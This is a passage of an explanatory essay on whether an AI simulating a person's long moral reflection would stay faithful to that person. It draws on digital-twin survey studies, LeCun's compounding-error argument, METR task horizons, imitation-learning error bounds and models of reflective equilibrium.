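| Size of experimental effects (real people = 1) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Excess of choices that maximize one's own earnings | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

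The row on ideology shows that the simulated people hold more consistent opinions than real people do. If Ana is a conservative who worries about farm animals, a model like this will tend to make her opinions more consistent, and the one it removes could be the one that would have mattered most in her reflection.

Richer information improved every row except the one on earnings. In one game, participants contributed 74% of their money to a common pool, while the fuller simulations contributed 56% and a model with no information about anyone contributed 50%. Peng and colleagues call this fault "hyper-rationality", and found that their twins also answered factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. Those perfect answers plausibly matter little here, since idealized reflection is supposed to make people better informed and more rational. But a simulated person who keeps more money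 hasn't necessarily reasoned any better than the real one, and may just be less generous.

Ye and colleagues trace such faults to the way companies train general-purpose models. The training rewards answers that human raters find helpful or socially desirable, and combining many raters' judgments favours typical views over unusual ones. If they are right, a larger model with the same training would not necessarily simulate a person more accurately.

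Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Both large studies took their participants from the United States, so they provide little evidence about how well a model could stand in for the rest of humanity, as CEV would require.

### Average misses and rare disasters

Like total variation distance, average accuracy doesn't distinguish small errors from monstrous ones. Suppose two simulations each answer 1,000 questions on a scale from 1 to 7. One misses 60 answers by a single point. The other misses 10 answers by six points, so that someone who strongly opposes torturing animals is recorded as strongly in favour. Both have an accuracy of 0.99 on the measure that Peng and colleagues used. Counting exact matches, as in the General Social Survey results, gives the first 94% and the second 99%.

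A good summary score can hide large errors in real results too. The smaller model that Park and colleagues trained further on participants' answers reproduced the size of experimental effects almost perfectly by their summary measure, with a median ratio of 1.0 to the effects in real people. But the ratios in the individual studies were 2.0, 0.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2, so the model doubled one effect and missed another entirely. In an experiment on power and trust, all 513 simulations with demographic information made the target choice in one condition and only 1 of 539 did in the other, while real people in the two conditions differed only modestly.

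For a long reflection, the rate of large errors probably matters more than the average error. The survey comparison covers about 158,000 answers (1,052 people times 150 questions), which is enough in principle to detect a type of mistake that occurs once in 50,000 answers. But it can only find mistakes that ordinary survey questions bring out. More questions about taxes and churchgoing won't reveal a large error that appears only after a simulated person adopts some strange moral theory.

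### Why reflection would be harder

These studies ask short questions, mostly with a fixed list of answers and about subjects people have already considered. Often the model has been told the answer or something close to it. Park and colleagues estimate that the interview states the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss. An interview with Ana today would not contain what she would conclude after forty years of thought.

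Models also do better on material that may have been in their training data. In a classic published experiment, twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with whatever option is preselected, but they didn't show it in a newly designed experiment on the same effect. Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins were partly reproducing published findings. The twins' answers also correlated less with people's answers on political questions and where social desirability was at stake, and a reflection on values would involve a lot of both.

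Other people's answers can make up for some of the information a model lacks about one person. In the revised study, a simple statistical program predicted as well as the interview simulations only once it had about 200 other participants' answers to a question. No such data exists for a century of reflection, because nobody has reflected that long. In all of these tests, the model also starts from a record of the real person, whereas in a long simulation it would soon be working from its own earlier output, which can make errors compound.

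A better model of human thinking in general might cope with this, and Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build one in *Centaur*, which *Nature* published in 2025. Their model is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, further trained on Psych-101, a trial-by-trial record of people's choices in psychology experiments. They see it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical assessment, grants that Centaur predicts the decisions of some participants in the test data well.

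*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people arrive at their choices. This wouldn't matter for many uses, but it does for reflection, because there is little reason to trust a model that has only learned regularities in recorded choices when it is applied where there are no records. Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT models. That may be because of the older Llama model underneath Centaur, or how the researchers formatted the questions, so it doesn't settle the argument.

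Brain emulation would instead copy the mechanism, by recording a brain's structure and activity in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Such a model might keep behaving like the brain's owner in situations nobody had observed. No one has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on this goal, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. Their technical report does not cover whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality. So there is not yet even a rough figure for ε in brain emulation to compare with the language models' 7 to 27 points.

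## Calculate how errors add up over many steps

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made famous an argument against language models that uses the same multiplication as the 37% chance of a thousand flawless steps. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In slides for a seminar at New York University, as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports, he gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

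P(correct) = (1 − e)^n,

where e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. This shrinks exponentially as n grows, and LeCun saw in it a basic limit on how reliable such models can be. A simulated reflection would be much longer than any answer, so if the argument is right, it applies there with more force.

The formula holds only if mistakes are independent and nothing later undoes them. LeCun's slides mention the independence condition, and in a 2024 interview he called it a strong assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses the interview in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Lex Fridman, the interviewer, asked whether a model might correct itself, because its training data would pull it back towards the truth. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether it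 describes real systems, especially those in which a checking program guides the model. If later steps can repair a mistake, e should count only the mistakes that nothing repairs.

Many tokens may also not matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens really depended on distant context, while the rest became easier to predict as the text went on. If e is 0.001 and all 1,000 tokens of an answer matter, the chance of a correct answer is 37%. If only 50 to 100 matter, it is between 90% and 95%. But if that share stays constant as the text grows, the chance still decays exponentially, only 10 to 20 times more slowly. The milder decay that the paper predicts requires the number of important tokens to grow more slowly than the text, or to level off. That may be true of an answer to a fixed question, but it's less plausible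 for Ana's century, in which new questions keep coming up.

Errors can also accumulate faster than the formula predicts. On repetitive tasks with one right answer at each position, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy dropped sharply somewhere between about 10 and 300 items, although the models could read far longer texts. The study describes this with a statistical model that links correctness at one position to correctness at the others. Without those links, the statistical model reduces to LeCun's exponential. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a mechanism that could produce such a drop, in which small errors inside the network are harmless until their combined size crosses a threshold and makes the output wrong. Its two-parameter formula matched the accuracy of three models on a variety of tasks,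 with deviations in some cases. If simulated reflection works like this, getting the first hundred steps right is weak evidence that the next thousand will be right.

### What a fixed failure rate gets wrong about long tasks

The best data on how AI systems perform on long tasks come from METR, a research organization. It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and times how long people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the agent succeeds at half the time.

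Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that these data fit a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks.

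The proposal also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25, so the agents failed short tasks more often than a fixed failure rate predicts.

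A fixed error rate predicts human success even less accurately. About half of METR's human participants succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a fixed rate predicts 0.4% success, but participants still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives a prediction of 6.25% because it halves the chance of success each time the task length doubles, when a fixed rate requires squaring it.)

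Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, when METR's data had grown to include newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5. He was persuaded by a fit that lets the failure rate change as the task goes on, using the Weibull curve

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the scale, and k sets the shape. With k = 1 the failure rate is constant. Below 1 it falls over time, and above 1 it rises. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For tasks eight times as long as the 50% horizon, these values give success rates of about 9% and 22%, and the second of these agrees with what METR saw in people.

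Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't support the conclusion that a simulated person who gets through the first stretch of a long reflection becomes less and less likely to go wrong. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 10% chance of failure in every hour, and the other half a 50% chance. Across all tasks, 30% of the attempts fail in the first hour, 24% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, and 19% in the third. The failure rate falls even though no task gets safer, because attempts at the hard tasks tend to fail sooner, leaving a growing share of attempts at easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

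Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. With a fixed failure rate, two one-hour attempts both succeed as often as a single two-hour attempt. If both one-hour attempts succeed more often than that, failure must be more likely in the second hour of the longer task than in the first. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the rate appeared to rise.

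In the 2026 release, whether the rate rose depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising rate when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when he kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The method also makes three assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm: long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, separate attempts are independent, and a longer task is like a shorter one with more time added.

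For reflection, the uncertainty about very reliable performance matters more than the direction of the trend. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give task lengths that differ by a factor of 20 for a 99% success rate. METR did not think it could confidently measure the task length even for a 95% success rate. A million-step reflection would need reliability far above 99%, so nobody can extrapolate to it from these curves.

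### The price of a mistake that nobody corrects

METR scores an attempt at a task as a success or a failure, but a reflection can go wrong for a while and then recover. Researchers in imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded examples, have a theory of how much such mistakes worsen the learner's overall performance.

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records what the expert did in each situation and trains the learner to predict it. If the expert is a careful driver, the recordings show only a car in the middle of the lane. A learner that drifts onto the verge has no example to follow there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

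Suppose the run has T steps and the learner makes a mistake with chance ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path. In the worst case it never gets back, so a mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps. The expected loss from step t is then ε(T − t), and adding up all the steps gives

ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … + 0 = εT(T − 1)/2 ≈ T²ε/2.

Doubling the length quadruples the loss, because there are twice as many chances to go wrong and each mistake spoils twice as many steps on average. For ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the sum gives a loss of about 50 steps. An exact count gives 48, because a learner that has left the path can't leave it again.

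Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a quadratic bound of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* as an extra loss of at most T²ε. This is twice the sum above because their ε is an average over the whole run, and the mistakes might come early. For example, if the learner is perfect except at the first step, where it has a 10% chance of error, its average error over 1,000 steps is 0.0001, but its expected loss is 10% of 1,000 steps, or 100.

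### Asking the expert what to do next

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to train the learner on the states that it actually reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this:

1. Record the expert and train a learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner run, and note every state it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat.

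The learner now has examples from the verge, including how to steer back onto the road. How much these examples help depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert makes every decision after it. If a good driver could get the car back into its lane within five steps, u is about 5. If the car has gone over a cliff, u is the number of steps left.

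They replace the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting with the last step. In the first run, the learner makes every decision. In the second, the expert takes over for the last step, in the third for the last two steps, and so on until the expert makes every decision. Each run differs from the next only in who makes one decision. The learner gets that decision wrong with probability ε, and the mistake adds at most u to the cost because the expert handles everything afterwards. There are T such comparisons, so the learner's extra cost is at most uTε.

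With u = 5, ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, that is half a step instead of 50. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with T, and needs a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here ε is instead the error on the states the learner reaches, which is usually harder to keep low than the error on the expert's own path.

Applying both calculations to other values shows how much depends on recovery:

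| One-step error ε | Steps T | Steps lost if no mistake is ever undone | Steps lost if a mistake costs at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 48 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 990,001 | 500 |
| 0.07 | 1,000 | 987 | 350 |

The last row uses the lower estimate of a language model's error on a survey question, 7 percentage points, as if one answer were one step. A simulated person with that error rate diverges from the real person after about 14 steps on average. Even if every mistake is corrected within five steps, a third of the steps could be wrong.

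Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and on playing Super Mario Bros., and it beat earlier methods on both. In the Mario experiment the expert was a planning program, which could answer as many questions as the learner needed without getting tired as a human would.

### Only the conclusion counts

A driver's mistakes count at every step on the road, but a reflection produces one result, so only its state at the end matters. If no mistake is ever undone, the chance that the simulated Ana is off her path at the end is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, or 9.5% for ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000. This chance grows roughly in proportion to T at first, without the quadratic term. If every mistake is corrected within five steps, only a mistake in the last five can affect the conclusion. The chance of that is about 0.05%, whether the reflection lasts a thousand steps or a million.

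In practice most mistakes might be harmless and a few permanent. The bound uTε is a poor guide here, because u measures the harm done by the worst mistake the learner could make. One kind of irreversible mistake makes u as large as T, however rare it is. Counting the permanent mistakes separately is more informative. Suppose the simulated Ana goes wrong once in 10,000 steps and one in 1,000 of these mistakes is permanent. She then makes a permanent mistake once in ten million steps. The chance that she has made one is 0.01% after a thousand steps, 9.5% after a million and 63% after ten million. LeCun's formula is correct for these mistakes, and over a long enough reflection they matter more than all the others. A test that compares a few hundred thousand answers with real people's would probably not find any of them.

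Whether a mistake is permanent depends on the real Ana as well as on the model. To find u for the simulated Ana who becomes a fanatic in her third year, we would have to put the real Ana in the same state, with the same beliefs and memories, and see whether she reasons her way out of it. If she wouldn't, a model that imitates her perfectly from then on will stay a fanatic too.

### Guarantees that don't get worse with length

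For years, researchers took the quadratic growth of error in behaviour cloning as a reason to prefer methods that go back to the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this growth comes from the older theory's assumption that the learner is trained by counting right and wrong predictions. They instead used the logarithmic loss, which is log(1/p) when the learner gives probability p to the expert's action. Companies already train language models with this loss.

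For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that the learner's shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses from, and R is the most reward that a whole run can earn. The formula doesn't include the horizon. If only Ana's final verdict counts, scored from 0 to 1, R is 1. With a million candidate models and δ = 5%, about 14,000 demonstrations would keep the expected loss below 0.01, whether each demonstration has a thousand steps or a million.

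The proof works with whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they visit the same states, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whether one follows the expert or the learner. This avoids the problem of the learner reaching states nobody recorded, because it can only reach them after a disagreement. A run with a disagreement can lose all its reward, but that is at most R. Training with the logarithmic loss makes such runs rare, at a rate that depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length.

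The theorem is little help in simulating reflection because each of those demonstrations is as long as the run to be imitated. "Horizon-independent" means that a longer task doesn't need more demonstrations, but each one must still cover the whole task. Applying the theorem to Ana's century would take thousands of recordings of that century, and anyone who had those recordings wouldn't need the simulation.

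The theorem has other conditions too, and a simulated reflection meets some of them better than others:

- **One rule for all steps.** The learner must use the same parameters throughout, as language models do. A simulated person normally would, because whatever changes from year to year is part of the state.
- **A model that can be exactly right.** The set of candidate models must contain the expert. If the best candidate still errs at a rate of 0.0001, the guarantee for the older training method grows by an amount proportional to R × T × 0.0001. With R = 1 that reaches 1 at 10,000 steps, at which point the guarantee is empty. Foster and colleagues do have a horizon-free result for imperfect models, but it requires the model to be close to the expert over whole runs, and a small error in each step usually makes that harder as the runs get longer.
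- **An expert without randomness.** Ana might reach verdict A or verdict B from the same start. With a random expert the shortfall shrinks with the square root of n instead of n, so in the example above the requirement rises from 14,000 demonstrations to something like 175,000, ignoring constant factors.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which each learner used the same type of network as its expert, so an exact copy was possible. Longer runs did not noticeably increase the learner's shortfall for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but they did in a language task where the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. A longer string has more open brackets to keep track of, so the expert had to be more complex. Reflection seems closer to the bracket task, because someone in the fortieth year has to take account of everything they have already concluded.

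### When no step is exactly right

All of this assumes that a step can be exactly right, as when a program that predicts words chooses the same word the person would have chosen. A robot arm that should move 10 centimetres is always slightly off, moving 10.01 or 9.98 instead.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, on some problems, any smooth, simple learner must make errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, relative to its errors on the expert's data. This holds even when the expert behaves smoothly and predictably and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. For example, a gap that starts at 0.0001 and grows by 10% per step reaches 1 in fewer than 100 steps.

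Their proof uses two possible systems that look the same in the expert's recordings but respond differently to small errors. The correction each system needs destabilizes the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, a controller that did nothing eventually had smaller errors than every controller that had learned from the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method can avoid exponential error growth by learning from the expert's recordings alone.

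*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two methods that robotics researchers already use to limit compounding errors. In action chunking, the learner looks at the state, chooses a whole sequence of actions, and carries them out before looking again. This gives its own small errors fewer chances to feed back into its decisions. It works if the system is stable when left alone. Where it isn't, researchers can add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data show how the expert recovers. This requires an expert who does recover, but unlike DAgger, it doesn't require going back to the expert after each round of training. In a simulation of a running robot, enough noise did about as well as more elaborate methods that return to the expert repeatedly.

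Zhang and colleagues treat stability as the continuous-system counterpart of recoverability. Both concern whether an expert who starts from a slightly wrong place ends up in the right one.

### Which case a simulated reflection resembles

If the simulated person is a language model that thinks in text, its steps are discrete. A disturbance inside the model that is too small to change the next word leaves no trace in the text, which fits Raju and Netrapalli's finding that errors appear only past a threshold. Error growth would then probably be closer to the polynomial bounds than the exponential ones. A brain emulation's state, however, consists of quantities such as voltages and connection strengths, none of which it would reproduce exactly, so the results for continuous systems are the more relevant warning.

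Neither kind of simulation exactly fits Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, though. Their lower bound relies on an outside world whose responses the learner doesn't know. In a reflection, the next state is whatever the thinker has just thought, so there is no unknown world to misjudge. But there is also no outside world to reveal mistakes, as an error message does for a programmer. METR's researchers noticed in transcripts of failed attempts that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, but still struggled without clear feedback. In Christiano's formalization, the simulated person can at least run any program, so they might discover a mistake in arithmetic. A mistaken view about the worth of animals would not produce an error message. CEV surrounds each person with other people who could object, but the AI would be simulating them too, and its errors might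 be biased in the same direction for all of them.

So the correction must come mostly from the simulated Ana's own way of thinking. If that tends to bring nearby lines of thought closer together (a contraction factor below 1), errors will stay small for as long as she thinks. If it drives them apart, errors will grow, and a better model will only delay that growth.

The last difference from the robots is that researchers can't keep asking the expert what to do. DAgger's guarantee depends on putting the real Ana into the state that the simulated Ana has reached. For the first few days this is roughly possible, because she could read what the simulation wrote and say how she would go on. By year 40 the simulated Ana has beliefs, habits and memories that the real one lacks and couldn't get from reading a summary. Noisy demonstrations would be easier to collect. Researchers could give volunteers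 a false premise or a bad argument at the start of a week's thinking, then record whether they had got rid of it by the end. This would give a rough idea of u for small mistakes made early on, but it could not show what happens to someone who has been reasoning from the same bad argument for thirty years.

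## Test whether reflection corrects errors or enlarges them

At every step, the gap between a simulated person and the real one changes in two ways. The model adds a fresh error of up to ε, and the thinking multiplies whatever gap was already there by the contraction factor L. In the worst case, then,

new gap = L × old gap + ε.

Let a gap of 1 be the typical distance between the views of two people picked at random, so that a simulated Ana at that distance is no closer to the real Ana than a stranger is. If the two start with the same views and the model adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction at each step, the gap after T steps is 0.001 × (L^T − 1)/(L − 1), or 0.001 × T when L is exactly 1.

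| L | Gap after 100 steps | Gap after 1,000 steps | Typical gap after 1,000 steps if the errors point in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1.01 | 0.17 | 2,096 | 148 |

With L = 0.99 the gap stops growing at ε/(1 − L), or 0.1, because each step then removes as much as it adds. With L = 1.01 it passes 1 at step 241, and from then on we can learn nothing about Ana from the simulation. The figure of 2,096 only reflects how far past that point we ran the formula. Making the model ten times more accurate delays that point to step 464, and a million times more accurate to step 1,620.

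After 100 steps the three cases look much alike, so it would be hard to tell from a short test whether a simulation will stay accurate forever or soon become worthless. Even with an L of 0.9999, the gap reaches 0.95 after a thousand steps and keeps growing towards 10. If each step had an error of 0.07, like the lower estimate for a language model's survey answers, L would have to be 0.3 or less to hold the gap at 0.1, which means reflection would have to remove at least 70% of the existing gap at each step.

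L is also unlikely to be the same throughout. Suppose reflection shrinks gaps by 1% per step for 900 steps, but enlarges them by 10% per step for 100 steps while Ana has a crisis of faith. A gap present at the start would end up about 1.6 times as large, even though reflection shrank it in nine-tenths of the steps.

The L in the formula can be the real Ana's, if we measure ε in the states the simulation reaches, or the model's, if we measure ε in the states the real Ana would reach. The model's L is much easier to find, because anyone can start two copies of the simulation from slightly different states and watch whether they draw together. But agreement among copies is not evidence that they are right. A model that led everyone to the same opinion would have an L close to 0, and its copies would agree even if Ana would never hold that opinion. In that case ε would be large in Ana's later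 states, where nobody can check it.

### Several places to end up

If L were below 1 in every state, everyone who reflected in the same way would end up agreeing, wherever they started. Ana's runs can settle firmly on two different verdicts only if small differences grow in some states. Mathematicians call an end point that draws in many starting points an attractor, and those starting points are its basin.

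To see what an error does here, put Ana's view on a line from 0 (verdict A, against animal farming) to 1 (verdict B, which allows it), and let each step of her reflection follow the rule

x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.02 · x_t (1 − x_t)(2x_t − 1).

Below 0.5 she drifts towards A, and above 0.5 towards B. L is 0.98 near either end and 1.01 at the midpoint. If the simulation adds an error of 0.001 towards B at every step, a simulated Ana who starts at 0.2 settles at about 0.06, which is still verdict A. If she starts at 0.45 she ends at B, though the real Ana would have gone to A. The same thing happens from every starting point between about 0.395 and 0.5. From any lower starting point, the simulated Ana still reaches verdict A, however long the reflection lasts.

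Near the boundary, the real Ana's verdict is probably unsettled anyway, since the bird outside her window could push her across. A model with small random errors would add a little to her existing randomness, and its verdicts might still be in about the right proportions. A model that always leans towards B is worse because it also changes the verdicts of people who were never close to the boundary by their own standards.

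The definition of reflection may itself affect where reflection ends up, if different starting definitions of volition fall, as Yudkowsky put it, into "different self-consistent attractors". He imagined the AI surveying possible starting procedures and their end points to see whether one obviously stood out. He also wanted the starting procedure to avoid irreversible steps, which was one of his reasons for extrapolating humanity together instead of granting each person their own extrapolated wishes. A collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, but individuals could not rewrite the rules for how their separate wishes interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

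### The true path of a slightly different person

When L is above 1, the simulation loses Ana, but it may still describe somebody. Take L = 1.01 again and work backwards from the simulated conclusion. At each step, ask where a real line of thought would have had to be in order to arrive there. Going backwards, gaps shrink by a factor of 1.01 instead of growing, so the thousand errors add up to less than

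0.001/1.01 + 0.001/1.01² + 0.001/1.01³ + … = 0.1.

So flawless reflection from some starting point within 0.1 of Ana's stays within 0.1 of the simulated path and ends exactly at the simulated conclusion. Mathematicians call this shadowing and have proved that it happens in certain kinds of chaotic system, which may or may not include human reflection.

How reassuring this is depends on what the simulation was meant to match. If Ana would accept the conclusions of someone whose starting views were a tenth as far from hers as a stranger's, perhaps because she regards her present views as partly accidental, then a shadowed path is nearly as good as her own. But the existence of a shadowed path doesn't show how common such people are. A model that always leans towards B will return only the conclusions of an Ana who started a little closer to B.

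Shadowing also fails when L is exactly 1. Suppose reflection doesn't change Ana's love for her sister. Then her path is flat, and so are the paths of everyone who starts near her. If the simulation loses 0.001 of that love at every step, the love falls from 1 to 0 in a thousand steps, and every flat path is at least 0.5 away from the simulated path at some point. So the simulated Ana takes a path that no real person would take. Attachments like this, which people don't argue themselves into, seem to be the most exposed to slow loss.

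### The arguments for self-correction and for drift

The argument for a low L starts from ordinary experience. People notice contradictions, recheck what surprises them and change their minds when the evidence goes against them. If the simulated Ana misremembers how much pain pigs can feel, she will probably come across the facts again and notice the conflict. When a conclusion rests on several independent reasons, she can also catch a mistake in one of them because it will conflict with the others.

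Yudkowsky relied on something like this when he wrote that the programmers don't need to get the extrapolation procedure exactly right the first time, because the extrapolated people can replace it. A rule changes if they would predictably regret it, and this works as long as they can still regret it.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong questions that condition in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. He considers someone who tries to reach reflective equilibrium, a state in which their moral principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together and they no longer want to change either. They stop when their morality is perfectly self-consistent, so they judge it only by its own standards. They hope that decent starting intuitions will lead to a decent result, but those intuitions are not part of the test for stopping. A nasty extrapolation of humanity's wishes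 would also be coherent and, by its own standards, need no further change.

Armstrong's second point is that if a process stops when it reaches a stable state, noise tends to make it stop too soon. For example, someone who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom will find it difficult to balance the two. Dropping one value at any moment would make things easier, and the dropped value would be unlikely to come back. A long process gives them many chances to drop one.

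The two arguments are compatible, because a person can be good at correcting verdicts and still drift in the standards by which they judge verdicts. Here is a minimal model of that, with invented numbers:

- new verdict gap = 0.9 × verdict gap + 0.1 × standards gap
- new standards gap = standards gap + 0.01 × verdict gap

With fixed standards, a wrong verdict's error would shrink by a tenth at each step and soon vanish. But here each step also moves the standards by a hundredth of the verdict's error, as happens when someone gets used to a conclusion. If the verdict starts with an error of 1 and the standards start with none, the verdict's error falls to 0.12 by step 40, and reflection seems to be correcting the mistake. The error then grows by 0.9% per step, because the verdict follows the standards and nothing corrects them, and it is back at 1 by step 281.

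Whether human reflection contains such a loop is an empirical question, and the size of the second coefficient largely determines whether errors shrink or grow. If standards also recovered on their own by 2% per step, both gaps would shrink toward zero.

Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about what would count as losing a value by mistake. One suggested that a person should resolve inconsistencies only in ways that don't make their morality simpler, and Armstrong replied that he had proposed something similar. Another pointed out that someone with one set of moral rules for people of one race and another set for everyone else makes their morality both simpler and more consistent by adopting a single set, which few would want to forbid. A third noted that Westerners have mostly stopped valuing the honour of their ancestors, although this value was consistent with their others, and attributed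 the change to the burden of keeping it up. So simplification alone doesn't show that a value was lost by mistake. One would have to know whether the real person would have made the same simplification.

A deeper objection from the same discussion is that values may have no end point. Societies have never reached a set of ultimate values, and if values are adaptations to circumstances, they will keep changing as circumstances do. In that case it makes little sense to read off a conclusion at step T, and the simulation would need to get the direction and speed of change right instead.

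### What happens when people reflect

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a computer model of reflective equilibrium. An artificial agent starts with commitments, which are sentences it accepts, and looks for a theory that systematizes them. It then adjusts each to fit the other until neither changes. The agent's score depends on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the current commitments are to the initial ones. The last criterion partly answers Armstrong, since it keeps the starting intuitions as part of the test.

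In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used a model of this kind to ask whether agents who start with different views converge. The agents reached more than one equilibrium, but they agreed more than they had at the start. This resembles the case of several attractors, in which L is below 1 in most places and above 1 at the boundaries. The evidence is about the method rather than about people, because the artificial agents handle a small stock of sentences whose logical relations never change, whereas people have to work out those relations and often get them wrong.

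With people, the results are less encouraging. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to let one person die to save several others. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they report that the order and wording of the cases affected the philosophers' answers as much as those of other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no less susceptible.

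The order of the cases created a gap between two groups that should not differ, and a short period of thought left the gap about the same size. In the recurrence, that means an L of about 1, at least over minutes. The experiment can't show what a month of reading and argument would do, but it counts against assuming that errors disappear just because a capable person stops to think.

A week-long experiment with volunteers, like the one for estimating u, would need to be surprisingly precise. Suppose that different introductions to a moral question put two groups 0.4 apart, and a week of reflection reduces the distance to 0.3. Over 168 one-hour steps, that reduction corresponds to an L of 0.9983 per step. With ε = 0.001, the gap between a simulation and its original would then level off at about 0.58, more than half the distance between the original and a stranger.

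### Texts that models rewrite fifty times

It is easier to run long experiments on language models than on people. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues gave a model a human-written text with an instruction, passed its output to a new instance of the same model with the same instruction, and repeated this 50 times. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. At every step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

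They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value.

The slope s is the equivalent of L for a whole chain. If s is 0.5, two texts that began 10 points apart end 5 points apart on average, which corresponds to an L of 0.986 per rewrite. If further chains behave the same way, the results approach I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. The slope's absolute value was below 1 for every combination of model, instruction and property.

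The attraction was stronger when the instruction was looser. It was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased one. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and in most chains it soon fell to almost nothing. An instruction to reflect is about as loose as one can give, so in simulated reflection the model's own tendencies could soon outweigh the starting text.

A single step did not reveal the tendency. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic texts than Llama3-8B after one rewrite but more toxic ones after nine. A text's difficulty was preserved after one elaboration but changed dramatically after many. Texts grew longer with some models and shorter with others. Most of the survey comparisons measured how closely a single answer resembled a human's, and a close resemblance would not have predicted these results.

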